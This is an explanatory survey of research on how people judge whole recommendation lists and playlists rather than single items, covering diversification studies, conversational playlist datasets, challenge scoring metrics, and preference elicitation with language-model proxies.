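Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, tested whether real readers judge a list by more than its individual items. They had noticed the problem themselves. Amazon recommended only Heinlein to one of them, and another complained of getting only Tolkien. Their method worked much like maximal marginal relevance, but it combined rankings instead of scores. It chose ten books from the 50 a reader would probably like most, and a *diversification factor* set how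 much topic differences counted relative to predicted liking.

In the study, 2,125 members of BookCrossing, a book-exchange community, each saw one list of books recommended by one of two standard algorithms. The diversification factor was set to one of six levels from 0 to 90 percent. The user-based algorithm recommends books liked by people with similar ratings, while the item-based algorithm recommends books whose ratings resemble those of books the reader already likes. Participants could rate their interest in each book but had to answer questions about the list as a whole.

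As diversification increased, the average rating of the individual books fell under both algorithms. Satisfaction with the whole item-based list, however, rose until the diversification factor reached about 40 percent, then declined. At 90 percent, it was lower than with no diversification. At the peak, no more than three of the ten books had changed on average. Diversification had no measurable effect on satisfaction with user-based lists.

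In these results, accuracy fell and satisfaction rose for only one of the two algorithms, although summaries often present this as the overall finding. The rise was also significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent. The book ratings used an odd scale. Interest ran from 1 to 4, but a book the reader had already read counted as 5, so a list could score lower just because it contained fewer such books. A recommendation list is also largely a set of alternatives, so these results may not apply to sets whose items a person receives together.

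Ziegler and colleagues also tried to predict each reader's satisfaction with a list from the average rating of its books and how well the reader thought it covered their interests. Both mattered, and together they explained about 30 percent of the variation in satisfaction. Each reader gave all these answers within minutes, so a good overall impression could have raised them all. Still, the average book rating was clearly not enough to predict satisfaction with a list.

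A later music study, *Quantitative User Perceptions of Music Recommendation List Diversity* (Robinson and Brown, 2021), had a stronger design because each of its 92 listeners judged six personalized lists of ten tracks. Two algorithms each produced an ordinary list, a list made as diverse as possible, and a diverse list without genres the listener rarely or never played. Listeners heard 30-second previews, rated every track and then judged the list.

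Listeners rated the tracks on the genre-filtered lists lower than those on the ordinary lists, yet they were at least as satisfied with the filtered lists as a whole. Afterwards, they also rated how far they agreed that they were "satisfied with each individual recommendation", and their agreement was at least as high for the filtered lists. Their impression of the whole list may have influenced how they remembered its tracks. People can therefore answer a question about items differently depending on whether they answer it during the list or after it.

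Other studies have found similar effects for films. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introductory survey, cites a study by Ekstrand and colleagues in which diversity improved satisfaction but too many unfamiliar films could reduce it. The length of a list, which no single film determines, also matters. According to *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031*, lists of twenty films took more effort than lists of five, which made choosing harder and left people less satisfied.

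A program could calculate a list's diversity instead of asking users about it. Jannach, Jesse and Bauer compared such calculations with people's judgments and found that the calculations can be a good substitute, but that researchers need to check the chosen formula for each application. This check requires at least some human judgments of whole lists.

### One rating for five films

The best evidence that item ratings may be enough comes from Sharma, Harper and Karypis (2019), in *Learning from Sets of Items in Recommender Systems*. They asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to give a single rating to each set of five films. They drew the films at random from those the user had already rated, so they could compare each set's rating with the ratings of its films. After removing people who answered too fast, they had ratings from 854 users for 29,516 sets.

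For most sets, the rating was within half a star of the average for its five films. The mean rating was 3.44 for sets and 3.50 for films. When all sets have the same size, ranking them by average or by sum gives the same order, so a program that added up ratings would usually have come close. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the similarity of the films' genres mattered and found no effect.

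Some users did depart from the average in a consistent way, especially when they liked some films in a set much more than others. Some gave ratings below the average, as if the worst films counted most, and others gave ratings above it. The researchers call this trait pickiness, and one of their formulas for it is

set rating = average of the film ratings + β × their standard deviation

where β (beta) is negative for a picky user. Take one set of five films rated 3.5 and another rated 5, 5, 3.5, 2 and 2. Both average 3.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and about 1.34 for the second. A user with a β of −0.5 would give the first set 3.5 and the second about 2.8.

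Like λ, β can't affect the rating of a single film, so two users with identical film ratings can have different values of it. But once the program has someone's β, it can calculate their rating for any set from their film ratings, without any information about how the films fit together.

Sharma and colleagues compared three rules on 17,552 sets whose films had fairly varied ratings. The typical error was 0.597 stars for the plain average, 0.521 for the formula with β, and 0.509 for a rule that used only each user's best or worst few films. But the last two rules have an extra setting for each user, and the researchers fitted it to the same ratings they used to measure the error, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

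In a harder test, programs learned from some set ratings and predicted others, without seeing any ratings of single films. The error was 0.624 for the plain average and 0.623 for the formula with β, compared with 0.630 for guessing each user's average set rating regardless of the films. The formulas for pickiness were more useful for the 135 users who departed furthest from the average. When programs learned from both kinds of rating, the error in predicting these users' ratings of single films fell from 0.975 with the plain average to 0.932 with β. This suggests that treating a picky person's set ratings as plain averages can also distort a program's estimate of how much that person likes each film.

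The study is much weaker evidence about sets that people choose for a purpose. Users were rating random sets of films they had already rated, not choosing five to watch over a weekend, and a random draw will rarely produce five near-identical films. If someone had asked Maya to rate random groups of songs from her collection, her answers might also have been close to the average of her ratings for the individual songs. Her complaint was about a list for a particular evening, with eleven songs by one singer. Fading memories may also explain part of the difference between set ratings and averages, because users had rated the films in the sets they scored below the average about five years earlier, compared with four years for other sets.

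### When item ratings are enough

Ignoring interactions does little harm when they are small. If Dana's λ were −0.1, her best list would be A1, A2 and B, worth 2.4, and the top three songs would be worth 2.3. Few people would notice the difference, and being asked a question to detect it might annoy them more than the slightly worse list. Interactions also don't matter if they rarely come up. In a collection with one song per artist, Dana's dislike of repeats could never affect her list.

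Ratings of single items can still identify the best set when interactions are large, if the interactions favor the items with the highest ratings. Theo's values are as far from additive as Dana's, but the three songs with the highest ratings are the best set for him because they happen to be by the same artist. This would not be true of a collection in which three songs by different artists are rated 0.9 each and three songs by one artist are rated 0.6 each. Choosing by ratings would give him the first three, which are worth 2.7 to him, but the other three are worth 3.3 because their three same-artist pairs add value.

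Judging whole lists also takes effort. In trial runs for *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, showing people three recommendation lists at once proved too demanding. Feedback on single items is usually easier to give, and a program can learn more from it by also recording what else was on the list. For example, if Dana rates A3 at 0.8 but dislikes it after A1 and A2, the program can calculate that two same-artist pairs lower the list's value to her by more than 0.8, so her λ is below −0.4. This single button press narrows λ down further than her first comparison of whole lists, which only put it below −0.13.

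But the calculation requires a separate value for A3. If the program has only played the song after A1 and A2, Dana's dislike could mean that she is tired of the artist or that she never liked the song. To find out which, the program would have to try A3 on a list without the artist's other songs, or ask her.

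## How people voice set preferences in conversation

Users can explain a "dislike" if they can also type a sentence. The Conversational Playlist Curation Dataset (Chaganty et al., 2023) records what people write when they can comment on a whole playlist as it grows.

### Two people and a playlist

The researchers hired 110 people as users and 10 others to play the recommender system. Researchers call such a stand-in a *wizard*, after the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. In this study the users knew they were writing to a person, so they may have written more freely than they would to a program.

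Each user thought of an occasion from their own life, such as walking to work, and asked for a playlist to suit it. The wizard searched for songs, added some to a shared list and wrote a reply. The user listened, pressed "like" or "dislike" on individual songs, and wrote back about how to improve the list. The researchers included the buttons so that people could rate single songs with them and keep their messages for broader comments.

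Wizards had to know a lot about music. In trial runs, wizards who didn't know the user's kind of music took longer and left the user to lead the conversation, so the researchers paired users and wizards by the genres they knew.

The dataset has 917 conversations and more than 22,000 ratings of songs, about a fifth of them negative. On average, a conversation has between five and six rounds and ends with a list of about 19 songs. These averages partly reflect the rules, since users had to complete at least five rounds and rate at least 15 songs, and wizards nudged them to finish after about 20 minutes. Each wizard handled about 92 conversations on average, so one person's habits could affect a tenth of the data.

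A program that replaced the wizard would have to *retrieve* songs that fit the conversation so far, *refine* the playlist by deciding which of those songs to add and how many, and write a reply that *explains* its choices or *asks* for more information. Chaganty and colleagues built programs only for retrieval and left the rest to future work. Of these tasks, refinement depends the most on set preferences, because it involves judging new songs against those already on the list. The researchers suggest adding the top few results or letting the user choose among them, but note that a better method could take the diversity of the results into account.

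### What people asked for

To find out what people talked about, the researchers labeled 220 turns from 41 of the conversations. Users stated a preference in 80 percent of turns.

| Subject of the preference | Share of users' preferences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artist | 46.0% | Drake, named as a favorite |
| Genre | 18.9% | Old-school rap |
| Activity | 10.7% | A playlist for a dance party |
| Sound | 6.6% | No long melodic hooks in workout music |
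| Mood | 6.1% | A song's hook is not upbeat enough |
| Other | 11.7% | Songs by British artists |

According to the paper, over 30 percent of preferences involved "soft attributes" such as activities, sounds and moods, but those three categories add up to only 23.4 percent. Adding the "other" category brings the total above 30 percent, but that category also contains requests about decades and nationalities, which are not especially soft.

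The large share for artists may be due as much to the wizards' search tool as to the users. YouTube search, which the wizards used, tended to return songs whose titles or artists contained the words in the query, so "Jay-Z" worked better than "upbeat". Chaganty and colleagues believe this influenced what the wizards asked. Wizards asked about preferences in 29 percent of turns, and 38.7 percent of those questions were about artists, 25.8 percent about the songs just shown and 21.0 percent about genres. A user asked "who are your favorite artists?" will usually name some, and that answer then counts as an artist preference.

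None of the categories is for cohesion or diversity. They record what a preference is about, but not whether it concerns one song or the whole list. For example, the researchers list "Lonnie Liston is nice. More similar artists would be good" as an artist preference, though elsewhere in the paper they use "More similar artists" to illustrate a preference for diversity. They also list a complaint that some songs "might be too similar" as a negative preference, a category that made up about 5 percent of the total. The published figures therefore don't show how often people voiced a preference about the set, but the conversations are public, so someone could count these preferences.

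### A purpose, an artist and a share of the list

In the clearest remarks in the conversations, users judge a song by whether it suits the playlist's purpose. One user who wanted a workout playlist pressed dislike on Jay-Z's "Young Forever". The user then wrote that the song was too slow for a workout playlist, but added, "Great song though." From the button press alone, a program could have concluded that the user disliked the song. The message shows that the program should keep the song for other occasions.

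The same user pressed "like" on another Jay-Z song, "So Ambitious", but later wrote that it was also too slow for workouts. The "like" may have meant only that the user thought the song was good, not that it belonged on this list.

A wish for fast workout songs isn't necessarily a set-level preference, since a program given the purpose can check each song against it separately. Stating a purpose can make a list much more cohesive without giving the program any information about how the songs interact. The instructions told users to make a playlist for a purpose, so the dataset can't show how often they would have mentioned one unprompted.

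Other remarks do concern the make-up of the list. A user who wanted music for a girls' night asked for some songs by Nicki Minaj. The wizard then suggested other artists, and the user liked a song by Cardi B but disliked one by Doja Cat and one by Latto. In the next message, the user asked for more Cardi B and said they didn't like the other artists' songs. The ratings already suggested which artist the user preferred, but only the message showed that one Cardi B song wasn't enough. The shop owner could similarly have said whether she wanted one pun or ten.

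An artist's name can also serve as an example of a style. The Lonnie Liston fan wanted different artists who resembled Liston, so the set had to vary in artist but be cohesive in other features. The fan didn't specify those features, which might include instruments, decade or mood. A wizard who knows jazz will have a better idea of which ones matter than a search tool that matches words.

### "Those might be too similar"

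One user asked for a playlist to fall asleep to, perhaps of instrumentals. The wizard offered some, and the user called them "pretty songs". The wizard took this as a request for more of the same and added songs "along a similar vein". The paper shows three songs from that batch, and the user liked two of them. But the user then wrote, "Those might be too similar", and added that they still preferred music without lyrics.

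The user had approved of most of the songs but still had a complaint about the set. The user wanted the songs to be alike in having no lyrics but more varied in some other way, and left the wizard to work out several things.

- **Which feature is too uniform.** The songs might share a tempo, an instrument, a mood or a style of production. With four possible features, the user could mean any one of them or any combination, which gives 15 possibilities.
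- **Which songs "those" refers to.** The user could mean that the newest songs are too much like one another, or that they are too much like the ones already on the list.
- **Whether anything should go.** The user may want the wizard to replace some songs or only to choose different ones from now on. If four songs on the list are slow piano pieces, there are 14 ways to replace one, two or three of them.
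- **How much to change.** In terms of DD-PREF, the complaint means that the actual diversity of some feature is below the desired diversity. If the actual figure is 0.3, the desired one could be anything above that, from slightly more variety to as much as possible.

Even if the wizard guesses the right feature, a program may measure its diversity differently than a listener would, as DD-PREF's treatment of tightly clustered tempos showed.

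The wizard asked no questions and replied with "some very different instrumentals". The paper shows three, by Led Zeppelin, the Beastie Boys and the Edgar Winter Group. The user liked the first and disliked the other two. The Led Zeppelin track is an acoustic guitar piece, while the Edgar Winter Group's "Frankenstein" is loud rock, which seems a poor choice for someone trying to sleep. The wizard appears to have overlooked that purpose while correcting the lack of variety. The new songs also differed from the old ones in so many ways that the two dislikes reveal little about which kind of variety the user wanted.

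A program that used only the ratings would have had even less information. The earlier batch got two likes and a dislike, and the "very different" songs got one like and two dislikes. Based on those ratings, the program could reasonably have gone back to songs like the earlier ones, which the user had just called too similar.

### Did the method bring out new preferences?

In their abstract, Chaganty and colleagues claim that their method leads people to express preferences they would not otherwise have expressed. Showing this would require comparing what people express under this method and another, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison. Every user had the buttons, the text box and the shared playlist. The researchers compare their dataset with five others on features such as the number of ratings per conversation, but not on what people said.

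Their account of how the buttons help is plausible. About 20 percent of the song ratings were negative, compared with about 5 percent of the preferences people put into words, as one would expect if people rejected songs mostly with the buttons and saved their messages for other things. But people may find it easier to write about what they want than about what they don't, with or without buttons. Some messages were also about single songs, such as the workout user's explanation of what was wrong with "Young Forever".

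The instructions could also account for part of the effect. The researchers encouraged users to be descriptive and to tell the system what they liked or disliked and why. People given the same advice while looking for a single song might also have talked about moods and activities.

To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign people to build a playlist with buttons alone, text alone or both, and have annotators count the comments about the whole list. A further group could ask for one song at a time. The study would also help test another claim in the abstract, that users can often give preferences about sets more efficiently than about single items. The paper doesn't measure this either.

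### One matching song counts as success

Chaganty and colleagues tested their retrieval programs with a score called *Hits@k*. At each turn, the program reads the conversation so far and returns a ranked list of songs. It scores 1 if at least one of the top *k* songs is in the user's target list, which excludes songs that have already come up, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the scores within each conversation and then across conversations.

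| Program | Hits@10 | Hits@20 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 popular songs every time | 7.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Matching words in the conversation to titles, artists and albums | 19.7% | 27.4% | 45.5% |
| Neural network trained for retrieval, then on these conversations | 27.5% | 36.2% | 49.6% |

The neural network was the best program the researchers tried, but on average it placed a matching song in its top ten for only about 28 percent of the turns in a conversation. They warn that word matching may have had an unfair advantage, because the wizards had found the songs with a search tool that seems to work much the same way.

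A hit doesn't always show that a program used what the person said. The program in the first row ignores the conversation and returns the same songs for a workout as for bedtime, yet it scores a hit in about 38 percent of turns when it can return 100 songs.

Hits@k also doesn't measure how well songs go together. Suppose Dana's target list is A1, B and C. A program that returns A1, A2 and A3 scores 1, and so does one that returns her exact list, even though the first list is worth 1.1 to her and the second 2.2.

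For refinement, the researchers propose *precision*, the share of a program's songs that are in the target, and *recall*, the share of the target's songs that the program finds. These measures would distinguish Dana's two lists, since only one song in the first list matches the target. But an equally good list made entirely of other songs would score zero on both, because the target is only one list that suited the user and there may be many others.

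The target lists seem to come mostly from feedback on individual songs. The researchers keep songs in the target if the user liked them, even if they were never added to the conversation history that the programs read. Conversations average 24.5 ratings, and about 80 percent are likes. That is about 19.6 likes per conversation, close to the average length of a target list. If likes determine the target, "So Ambitious" probably counts as a correct answer for the workout playlist, although the user said it was too slow.

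This test also differs from a real conversation in that the researchers, to compare programs fairly, gave each one the history of the human wizard's choices at every turn. A program that would have filled the list with near-identical songs therefore never had to respond to a user's complaint about it.

### The 2026 challenge: one track per turn

Paid conversations are expensive to collect, and many later datasets use language models or existing text instead. *Generating Synthetic Data for Conversational Music Recommendation Using Random Walks* (2023) attributes the limited practical use of conversational recommenders to a lack of rich and diverse training conversations. In *TalkPlayData 2*, Choi, Doh and Nam (2025) describe synthetic conversations in which one language model plays a listener and another plays the recommender.

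The listener model has a goal that the recommender model cannot see. Over eight turns, the recommender picks one track at a time from a pool of 16 to 32 tracks, all from one listening session by a real person. The listener model records whether each track made progress toward the goal. These judgments could in principle reflect each track's marginal value given what has already played, but no one rates the eight tracks together.

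The goals come from 11 topics, including lyrics, mood, era and album art. One topic covers gradual changes, such as moving from hard rock to modern rock, which is a preference about the order of a set. None is specifically about variety or how well the tracks fit together.

These conversations became the basis of the *RecSys 2026 Challenge*, a competition run with ACM RecSys, a leading conference on recommender systems. Entrants receive the conversation so far and must return 20 ranked tracks and a written reply. The correct answer for each turn is the single track that the recommender model chose. An earlier edition with the same data, NLP4MusA's *Shared Task* (2025), also scored ranked tracks turn by turn.

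Garg, Jain and Fazekas (2026), in *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation*, give the formula for the overall score:

0.5 × nDCG@20 + 0.3 × (judge's rating − 1) ÷ 4 + 0.1 × lexical diversity + 0.1 × catalog diversity

The judge is a language model that rates the written reply from 1 to 5, and lexical diversity measures the variety of the wording. The main term, *nDCG@20*, rewards a program for ranking correct tracks near the top. When only one track is correct, it equals

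1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

so the program earns 1 for ranking that track first, 0.5 for ranking it third and about 0.23 for ranking it twentieth. The other 19 tracks make no difference. They could all be by the same singer or by 19 different ones.

Catalog diversity counts unique tracks across all the recommendations to all users, so it doesn't measure variety within one person's set. Twenty nearly identical songs for one person would count as 20 unique tracks. It also has almost no effect on the overall score. Garg and colleagues define it as a fraction of the recommendations, but the values they report, around 0.03, make more sense as a fraction of the catalog. The final test had 80 conversations, so a program that gave one list of 20 tracks in each could recommend at most 1,600 of the 47,071 tracks, or 3.4 percent. If the organizers calculated it this way, the term could add no more than about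 0.003 to the overall score.

The main term may even reward sameness. Garg and colleagues found that when the last three correct tracks came from one album, the next came from it 58.1 percent of the time, against a base rate of about 15 percent. Moving the rest of the album to the top of the list raised their nDCG on 80 development conversations from 0.277 to 0.388. They left this reordering out of their final entry, partly because the pattern may come from how the data was made. People often play albums through, and each pool of tracks comes from one person's listening session, so the pattern could easily appear without any listener asking for more of the same album.

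### When the label contradicts the request

Many tracks would fit a request such as "something moody for late-night driving", so comparing the response with a single correct track is a poor test. That comparison should work better when the user names a song. Suresh (2026), in *When the Label Ignores the Request*, checked this in the challenge's development data with a program that looked for requests for an exact song and matched them to the catalog.

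It found 82 such requests in 8,000 turns. In 41 of them, the official answer was a different track. In one case, the simulated listener asked for "Mothership Connection (Star Child)" by Parliament, but the official answer was "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer.

Such conflicts are likely because, when the conversations were generated, the recommender model could only choose from a small pool and could not repeat a track. It had to substitute another track whenever the listener named a song that was not among those left. The share of exact requests that conflicted with the official answer rose from about a sixth in the first turn to more than two-thirds in turns five to eight.

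The audit's program misses some requests, and a language model that checked 40 of those it found in the training data labeled three as mistaken. Exact requests made up only 1 percent of turns, so the result doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. Suresh, who also competed in the challenge, describes the official answers as faithful records of what the recommender model chose and doesn't judge which track was correct.

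The problem was easy to reduce for exact requests. Suresh retrained a ranking program after adding the requested songs as additional correct answers in 1.5 percent of the training turns. It ranked the requested song first in 66 of the 82 cases, compared with 46 for an otherwise similar program trained only on the official answers. Its official score rose only from 0.1908 to 0.1914, so an entrant could ignore or honor these requests with almost no effect on its score.

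A comment like "too similar" has no such remedy. Suresh screened 125 broad requests, such as those for an upbeat song, and could not establish a set of correct tracks from the catalog for any of them. Requests for "something else" were also unsuitable. When the program avoided the track the listener had rejected, its official score fell slightly, and the audit showed no gain in satisfying the request. Complaints about a whole list would be harder still to check against a single track, so the audit cannot show how often the official answers go against them.

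### Scoring the whole list

Using real conversations doesn't by itself solve the scoring problem. *Reddit2Deezer* (Kim and McAuley, 2026) contains about 190,000 exchanges in which Reddit users recommended music to one another. Replies in the original text recommend 1.5 items on average. The paraphrased version has a separate conversation for each item, so a reply that suggested three songs together becomes three replies with one song each. That version no longer shows which songs a person thought belonged together. Kim and McAuley score programs on both versions by whether they find the recommended items.

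Some newer systems produce lists in reply to a request but still score them mainly by their individual items. *WeMusic-Agent* (Bi, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends up to five songs at a time. The training reward adds up a score for each song, based on whether the song exists, fits the request and suits the user, then multiplies the sum by a factor that grows with the number of songs. The paper's "diversity" score for a list is the number of valid songs on it, so five relevant songs with the same singer and tempo would get the maximum score.

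*SongSage* (2026) includes a test of how well a model understands whole, existing playlists, using 5,000 from NetEase Music. A language model writes a description of each playlist, and the test checks whether queries written for that playlist retrieve its description. A system would need this understanding before it could improve a playlist.

*Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) scores generated playlists on how well the songs fit together, how varied they are and how much one playlist differs from another. The results show why a single score isn't enough. By one measure, one method always met the genre requirement for synthwave, a style of electronic music, but its diversity score was 0.02 and its playlists were nearly identical. A score for genre alone would have favored this method over another that was less strict about genre but produced much more variety.

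These scores come from formulas, which may not match a listener's judgment. In *DJustify* (2026), people rated complete DJ sets from a system that can plan a set around a story and from a version that made the same kind of transitions between songs but had no story. Listeners rated the transitions about equally, but they rated the planned sets about 1.9 points higher for how well the story held together, a difference that ratings of the transitions alone would have missed. The two versions chose different songs as well as different orders, so the study can't separate the effects of song choice and order. The planned sets' advantage in story coherence over a simpler automatic crossfade system was not statistically significant.

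In the playlist conversations from 2023, users also judged whole lists. At the end, each user rated how complete the playlist was and how satisfied they were with it. Chaganty and colleagues use these ratings to describe how the sessions went, but not to score the retrieval programs. A researcher could use them to study which kinds of reply tend to precede a list the user likes, although with ten wizards and mostly satisfied users, there may be little variation to learn from.

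## Which questions bring a set preference out

When the user who wanted bedtime music wrote that the songs might be too similar, the wizard guessed what to change instead of asking. Several kinds of question could have helped, and they differ in how much the answers reveal about interactions between items and in how much work they take.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer shows about interactions | What the person has to do |
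|---|---|---|---|
| Value query | "What are the apple and the bread worth to you together?" | The exact size of an interaction, once the separate values are known | Put a number on a set |
| Comparison query | "Would you rather have this list or that one?" | Which side of a threshold the interaction is on | Judge two sets |
| Demand query | "Apples cost $6 and bread costs $10. What will you take?" | Which set beats all the others at those prices | Search through the sets |
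| Request for example sets | "Can you show me a playlist you love?" | Which combinations have worked, but not why | Find or build a set |
| Open question | "What should the list be like as a whole?" | Any wish that comes to mind, often without an amount | Think of the wish and put it into words |

Value queries give the most exact answers. Three of them yield Bob's values of $5, $7 and $15, so the interaction between apple and bread is exactly $3. Measuring every pair among thirty songs this way would take 465 queries, and many people could not say what a playlist is worth to them.

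Users can answer a comparison query without giving numbers, but each answer reveals less than a numerical one would. The program needed two comparisons from Dana to narrow down her λ enough to find her best list, where λ is the amount each same-artist pair adds to a list's value.

One answer to a demand query can provide as much information as many comparisons. Bob dropped the apple when only bread got more expensive, which shows that he wanted the apple partly to go with the bread. A playlist has no prices, but the program could ask Dana to pick her best three of the five songs. If she picks A1, B and C, her λ must be below −0.3. One answer is enough here because Dana has compared all ten possible lists. With thirty songs and room for five, she would have 142,506 lists to compare, and she would probably settle for the first good one. If the program treated that list as her best, it would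 draw false conclusions about the lists she never considered.

DD-PREF learns from example sets, which are easy to give if the person already has some. But a playlist with no repeated artist could come from someone who hates repeats or from someone who has never thought about them.

An open question can bring out a wish that the program has no other way to ask about, and the reply may include amounts. In an example from *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), a program asks a simulated shopper about jars of jam. The shopper names two low-sugar jams and offers up to $10 for a single jar but $17 for both. If each jar is worth $10 alone, the interaction is −$3. More often, a reply gives a direction without an amount. "Not too much of one singer" shows that λ is negative, but not whether two songs would be too many.

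### Why a program can't ask about everything

If people could value bundles of goods in any way, no way of choosing questions would keep their number manageable. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 proof by Nisan and Segal that finding the best division of the goods can then take a number of bids that grows exponentially with the number of goods.

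Suppose two people want to split thirty songs so that each gets fifteen. There are 155,117,520 possible sets of fifteen. Suppose each person finds every set either good or bad, and knowing their view of one set doesn't help you predict their view of another. A full description of one person's taste then needs a separate yes or no for every set. Better wording can't shorten it, because there are too many possible tastes for shorter descriptions to distinguish. To find a split that suits both people, or to be sure that none exists, they may have to exchange about that much information.

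The proof concerns dividing goods among several people. Someone choosing alone could name her favorite set in one short message, but she would have to find it first. If she leaves the search to a program that can only ask what particular sets are worth, it might have to ask about millions of ordinary sets before finding an excellent one.

The bound assumes that values are arbitrary, but real tastes usually have some structure. Describing preferences over thirty songs with a score for each song and an interaction for each pair takes only 465 numbers, and the president's wishes for his committee needed only five.

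Prior knowledge also helps. A program can use the fact that people often want a tablet and a stylus together to guess what a buyer wants, then ask only about how this buyer differs. With either method, someone with very unusual tastes would still need to answer many questions, and a program that relies on its assumptions may serve her badly without detecting the problem.

### Taking items out until the value drops

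Huang and colleagues compare their own programs with a classical method that Lahaie and Parkes published in 2004. It learns a person's values in the form of an XOR bid, a list of packages with a value for each. The value of any set is the highest value of a listed package that it contains:

v(S) = max { v(P) : P is on the list and P ⊆ S }

The list starts with only the empty package, worth nothing, and the program extends it as follows:

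1. Set the price of every set to the value that the current list gives it, offer the person a set, and ask whether she would prefer a different one at these prices.
2. If she is satisfied, stop. Otherwise, ask her what the set she prefers is worth.
3. Take one item out of that set and ask for the value again. If the value is the same, leave the item out. If it has changed, put the item back.
4. Once every item has had its turn, add the remaining package to the list with its value and return to the first step.

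Suppose Bob is choosing from an apple, some bread and a lemon, and he has no use for the lemon. Everything is free at first, so he asks for all three, which are worth $15 to him. Removing the apple lowers the value to $7, so it goes back in. Removing the bread then lowers the value to $5, so it goes back in too. Removing the lemon leaves the value at $15, so it stays out. The program lists the apple and bread together at $15.

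Any set with both apple and bread now costs $15, and everything else is still free. Bob asks for the bread, and the program lists it at $7. In the next round he asks for the apple, and the program lists it at $5. Every set then costs what it is worth to him, so he has no reason to ask for another, and the program stops.

This took four demand queries and six value queries, not counting questions about an empty basket. Asking for the value of each of the seven possible sets would have been quicker. The method saves questions when there are many goods and the person cares about only a few packages. If there were thirty goods and Bob still wanted only apples and bread, the program would need fewer than a hundred value queries, although there are over a billion sets.

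The method does badly on the simplest kind of preference, in which a set's value is the sum of its songs' values. Nora's preferences are of this kind, so removing any song from a set lowers the set's value, and the program has to list every set as a separate package. Her five songs require 31 packages, although five ratings would have been enough to describe her preferences.

XOR bids also assume that an extra item never makes a set worse. This is reasonable at an auction, where a bidder can discard an unwanted item, but an unwanted song on a playlist still plays. Dana values A1 and A2 at 1.3 together, and adding A3 lowers the playlist's value to 1.1. If the pair is recorded at 1.3, the formula values all three songs at 1.3 or more. The removal step would make the same mistake, because taking A3 out changes the value, so the program would put it back. The method therefore can't record "too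 many songs by one singer", a common complaint about playlists.

It also depends on exact answers. If Bob said $15 the first time and $14 the next, the program would conclude that he needed the lemon.

### Language models that answer for the person

A *proxy* is a program that learns a person's preferences and answers questions about them on that person's behalf. In the auctions that Huang and colleagues study, each bidder has a proxy. The auctioneer collects an XOR bid from every proxy, works out a division of the goods and their prices, and asks whether everyone is satisfied. If a bidder isn't, their proxy has to revise its bid, usually after asking them another question.

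The researchers kept this auction and gave the proxies a language model in stages. They ran nine auctions, each with three bidders and six goods, which were electronics, preserves, or scooters and bikes. A language model played all 27 bidders. The researchers counted how many times a proxy had to consult its bidder before the auction reached 75 percent of the highest possible total value.

| What the proxy does | Interactions needed |
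|---|---|
| Follows the classical method | About 10 |
| Lets a language model choose the value and demand queries | About 10 |
| Also has the model estimate values it hasn't asked for | 4 |
| Also asks one open question at the start | 2 |

Letting the model choose the questions made little difference. The improvement came from its guesses about sets nobody had asked about, and then from the open question, which gave it more to base those guesses on. The proxies multiplied each guess by 0.75 to avoid bidding too much. They also had the model estimate each set separately, which is feasible for six goods (64 sets) but not for thirty songs (about a billion sets).

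Guessing helps most when a rough answer is enough. Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid proxy that relies on the language model for ten rounds and then gradually switches to the classical method. Over the first 50 interactions, the hybrid's estimates were closer to the bidders' true values than the classical proxy's, but the classical proxy needed about ten fewer rounds to learn those values exactly.

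These results may overstate how well the language model performs, because GPT-4o mini played both the proxies and the bidders. If a model tends to give a tablet a certain value, it can guess the values of a bidder played by the same model. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, produced similar values from the same descriptions of bidders. This shows that the descriptions were clear, but not that people would have such values.

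One description is of Cecilia, a digital artist who would pay $120 for a stylus, $600 for a tablet and $720 for both. It presents the two as complements, yet $720 is exactly the sum of the separate prices. The description later includes a premium of 20 to 30 percent that she pays for such combinations. A proxy that guessed shop prices would do well with Cecilia without learning anything about interactions between items. Huang and colleagues leave tests with human bidders to future work.

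Soumalias and colleagues use a proxy for choosing university courses. Some business schools, including Wharton and Columbia's, assign courses with Course Match, a system in which students score each course on a form and can mark pairs as worth more or less together. Soumalias and colleagues report that a laboratory study by Budish and Kessler found that students made limited use of the form's features and sometimes seemed to make errors. A later version of the system therefore also asks students to compare pairs of schedules.

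With the proxy, the student fills in the form and writes one description of what she wants. A language model then answers roughly 300 comparisons for her, and another program learns her values from the form and these answers. In the paper's example, the student wants her classes close together so that she has an extra day off (compactness). She would like to take courses A and B together (complements), and she needs D or E but not both (substitutes, and a requirement to cover).

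In the simulation, each student received five courses, and every course had room for everyone. The proxy raised the value of a student's schedule by an average of 19.3 percent over the form alone. When the student answered twenty comparisons herself, the increase was 14.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the proxy runs from about 13 to 26 percent, so the proxy may not have been better than the twenty comparisons, but it achieved a similar gain without the student having to answer any.

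The gain was an average, and about one student in four got a worse schedule with the proxy than with the form alone. The gain also depended on how badly students filled in the form. When the researchers halved the setting that controls these mistakes, the gain shrank to 3.9 percent, which could have been due to chance.

The language-model proxy answered about 72 percent of the comparisons correctly. A program can still learn from such answers if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out. Soumalias and colleagues tested this with artificial answers containing random errors. At 70 percent accuracy the gain was 26.5 percent, and at 55 percent the schedules were about 14 percent worse than with the form alone. The proxy was slightly more than 70 percent accurate but produced a smaller gain, possibly because its errors were not random. If it misinterprets what a student wrote about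 labs, for example, it may get every comparison involving a lab wrong, and more comparisons would not correct that.

Another language model wrote all the descriptions from the simulated students' true values, including their complements and substitutes. A real student might forget to mention D and E. Both studies therefore show what a language model can do with a good description, but they don't measure how often people provide one.

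### Questions put to real people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested interviews by a language model, which they call *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), in a study of 388 people. Some participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, while others wrote down their preferences or labeled examples. The model then predicted each person's opinion of 16 articles, 28 situations in which someone steals a loaf of bread, or 54 possible e-mail addresses.

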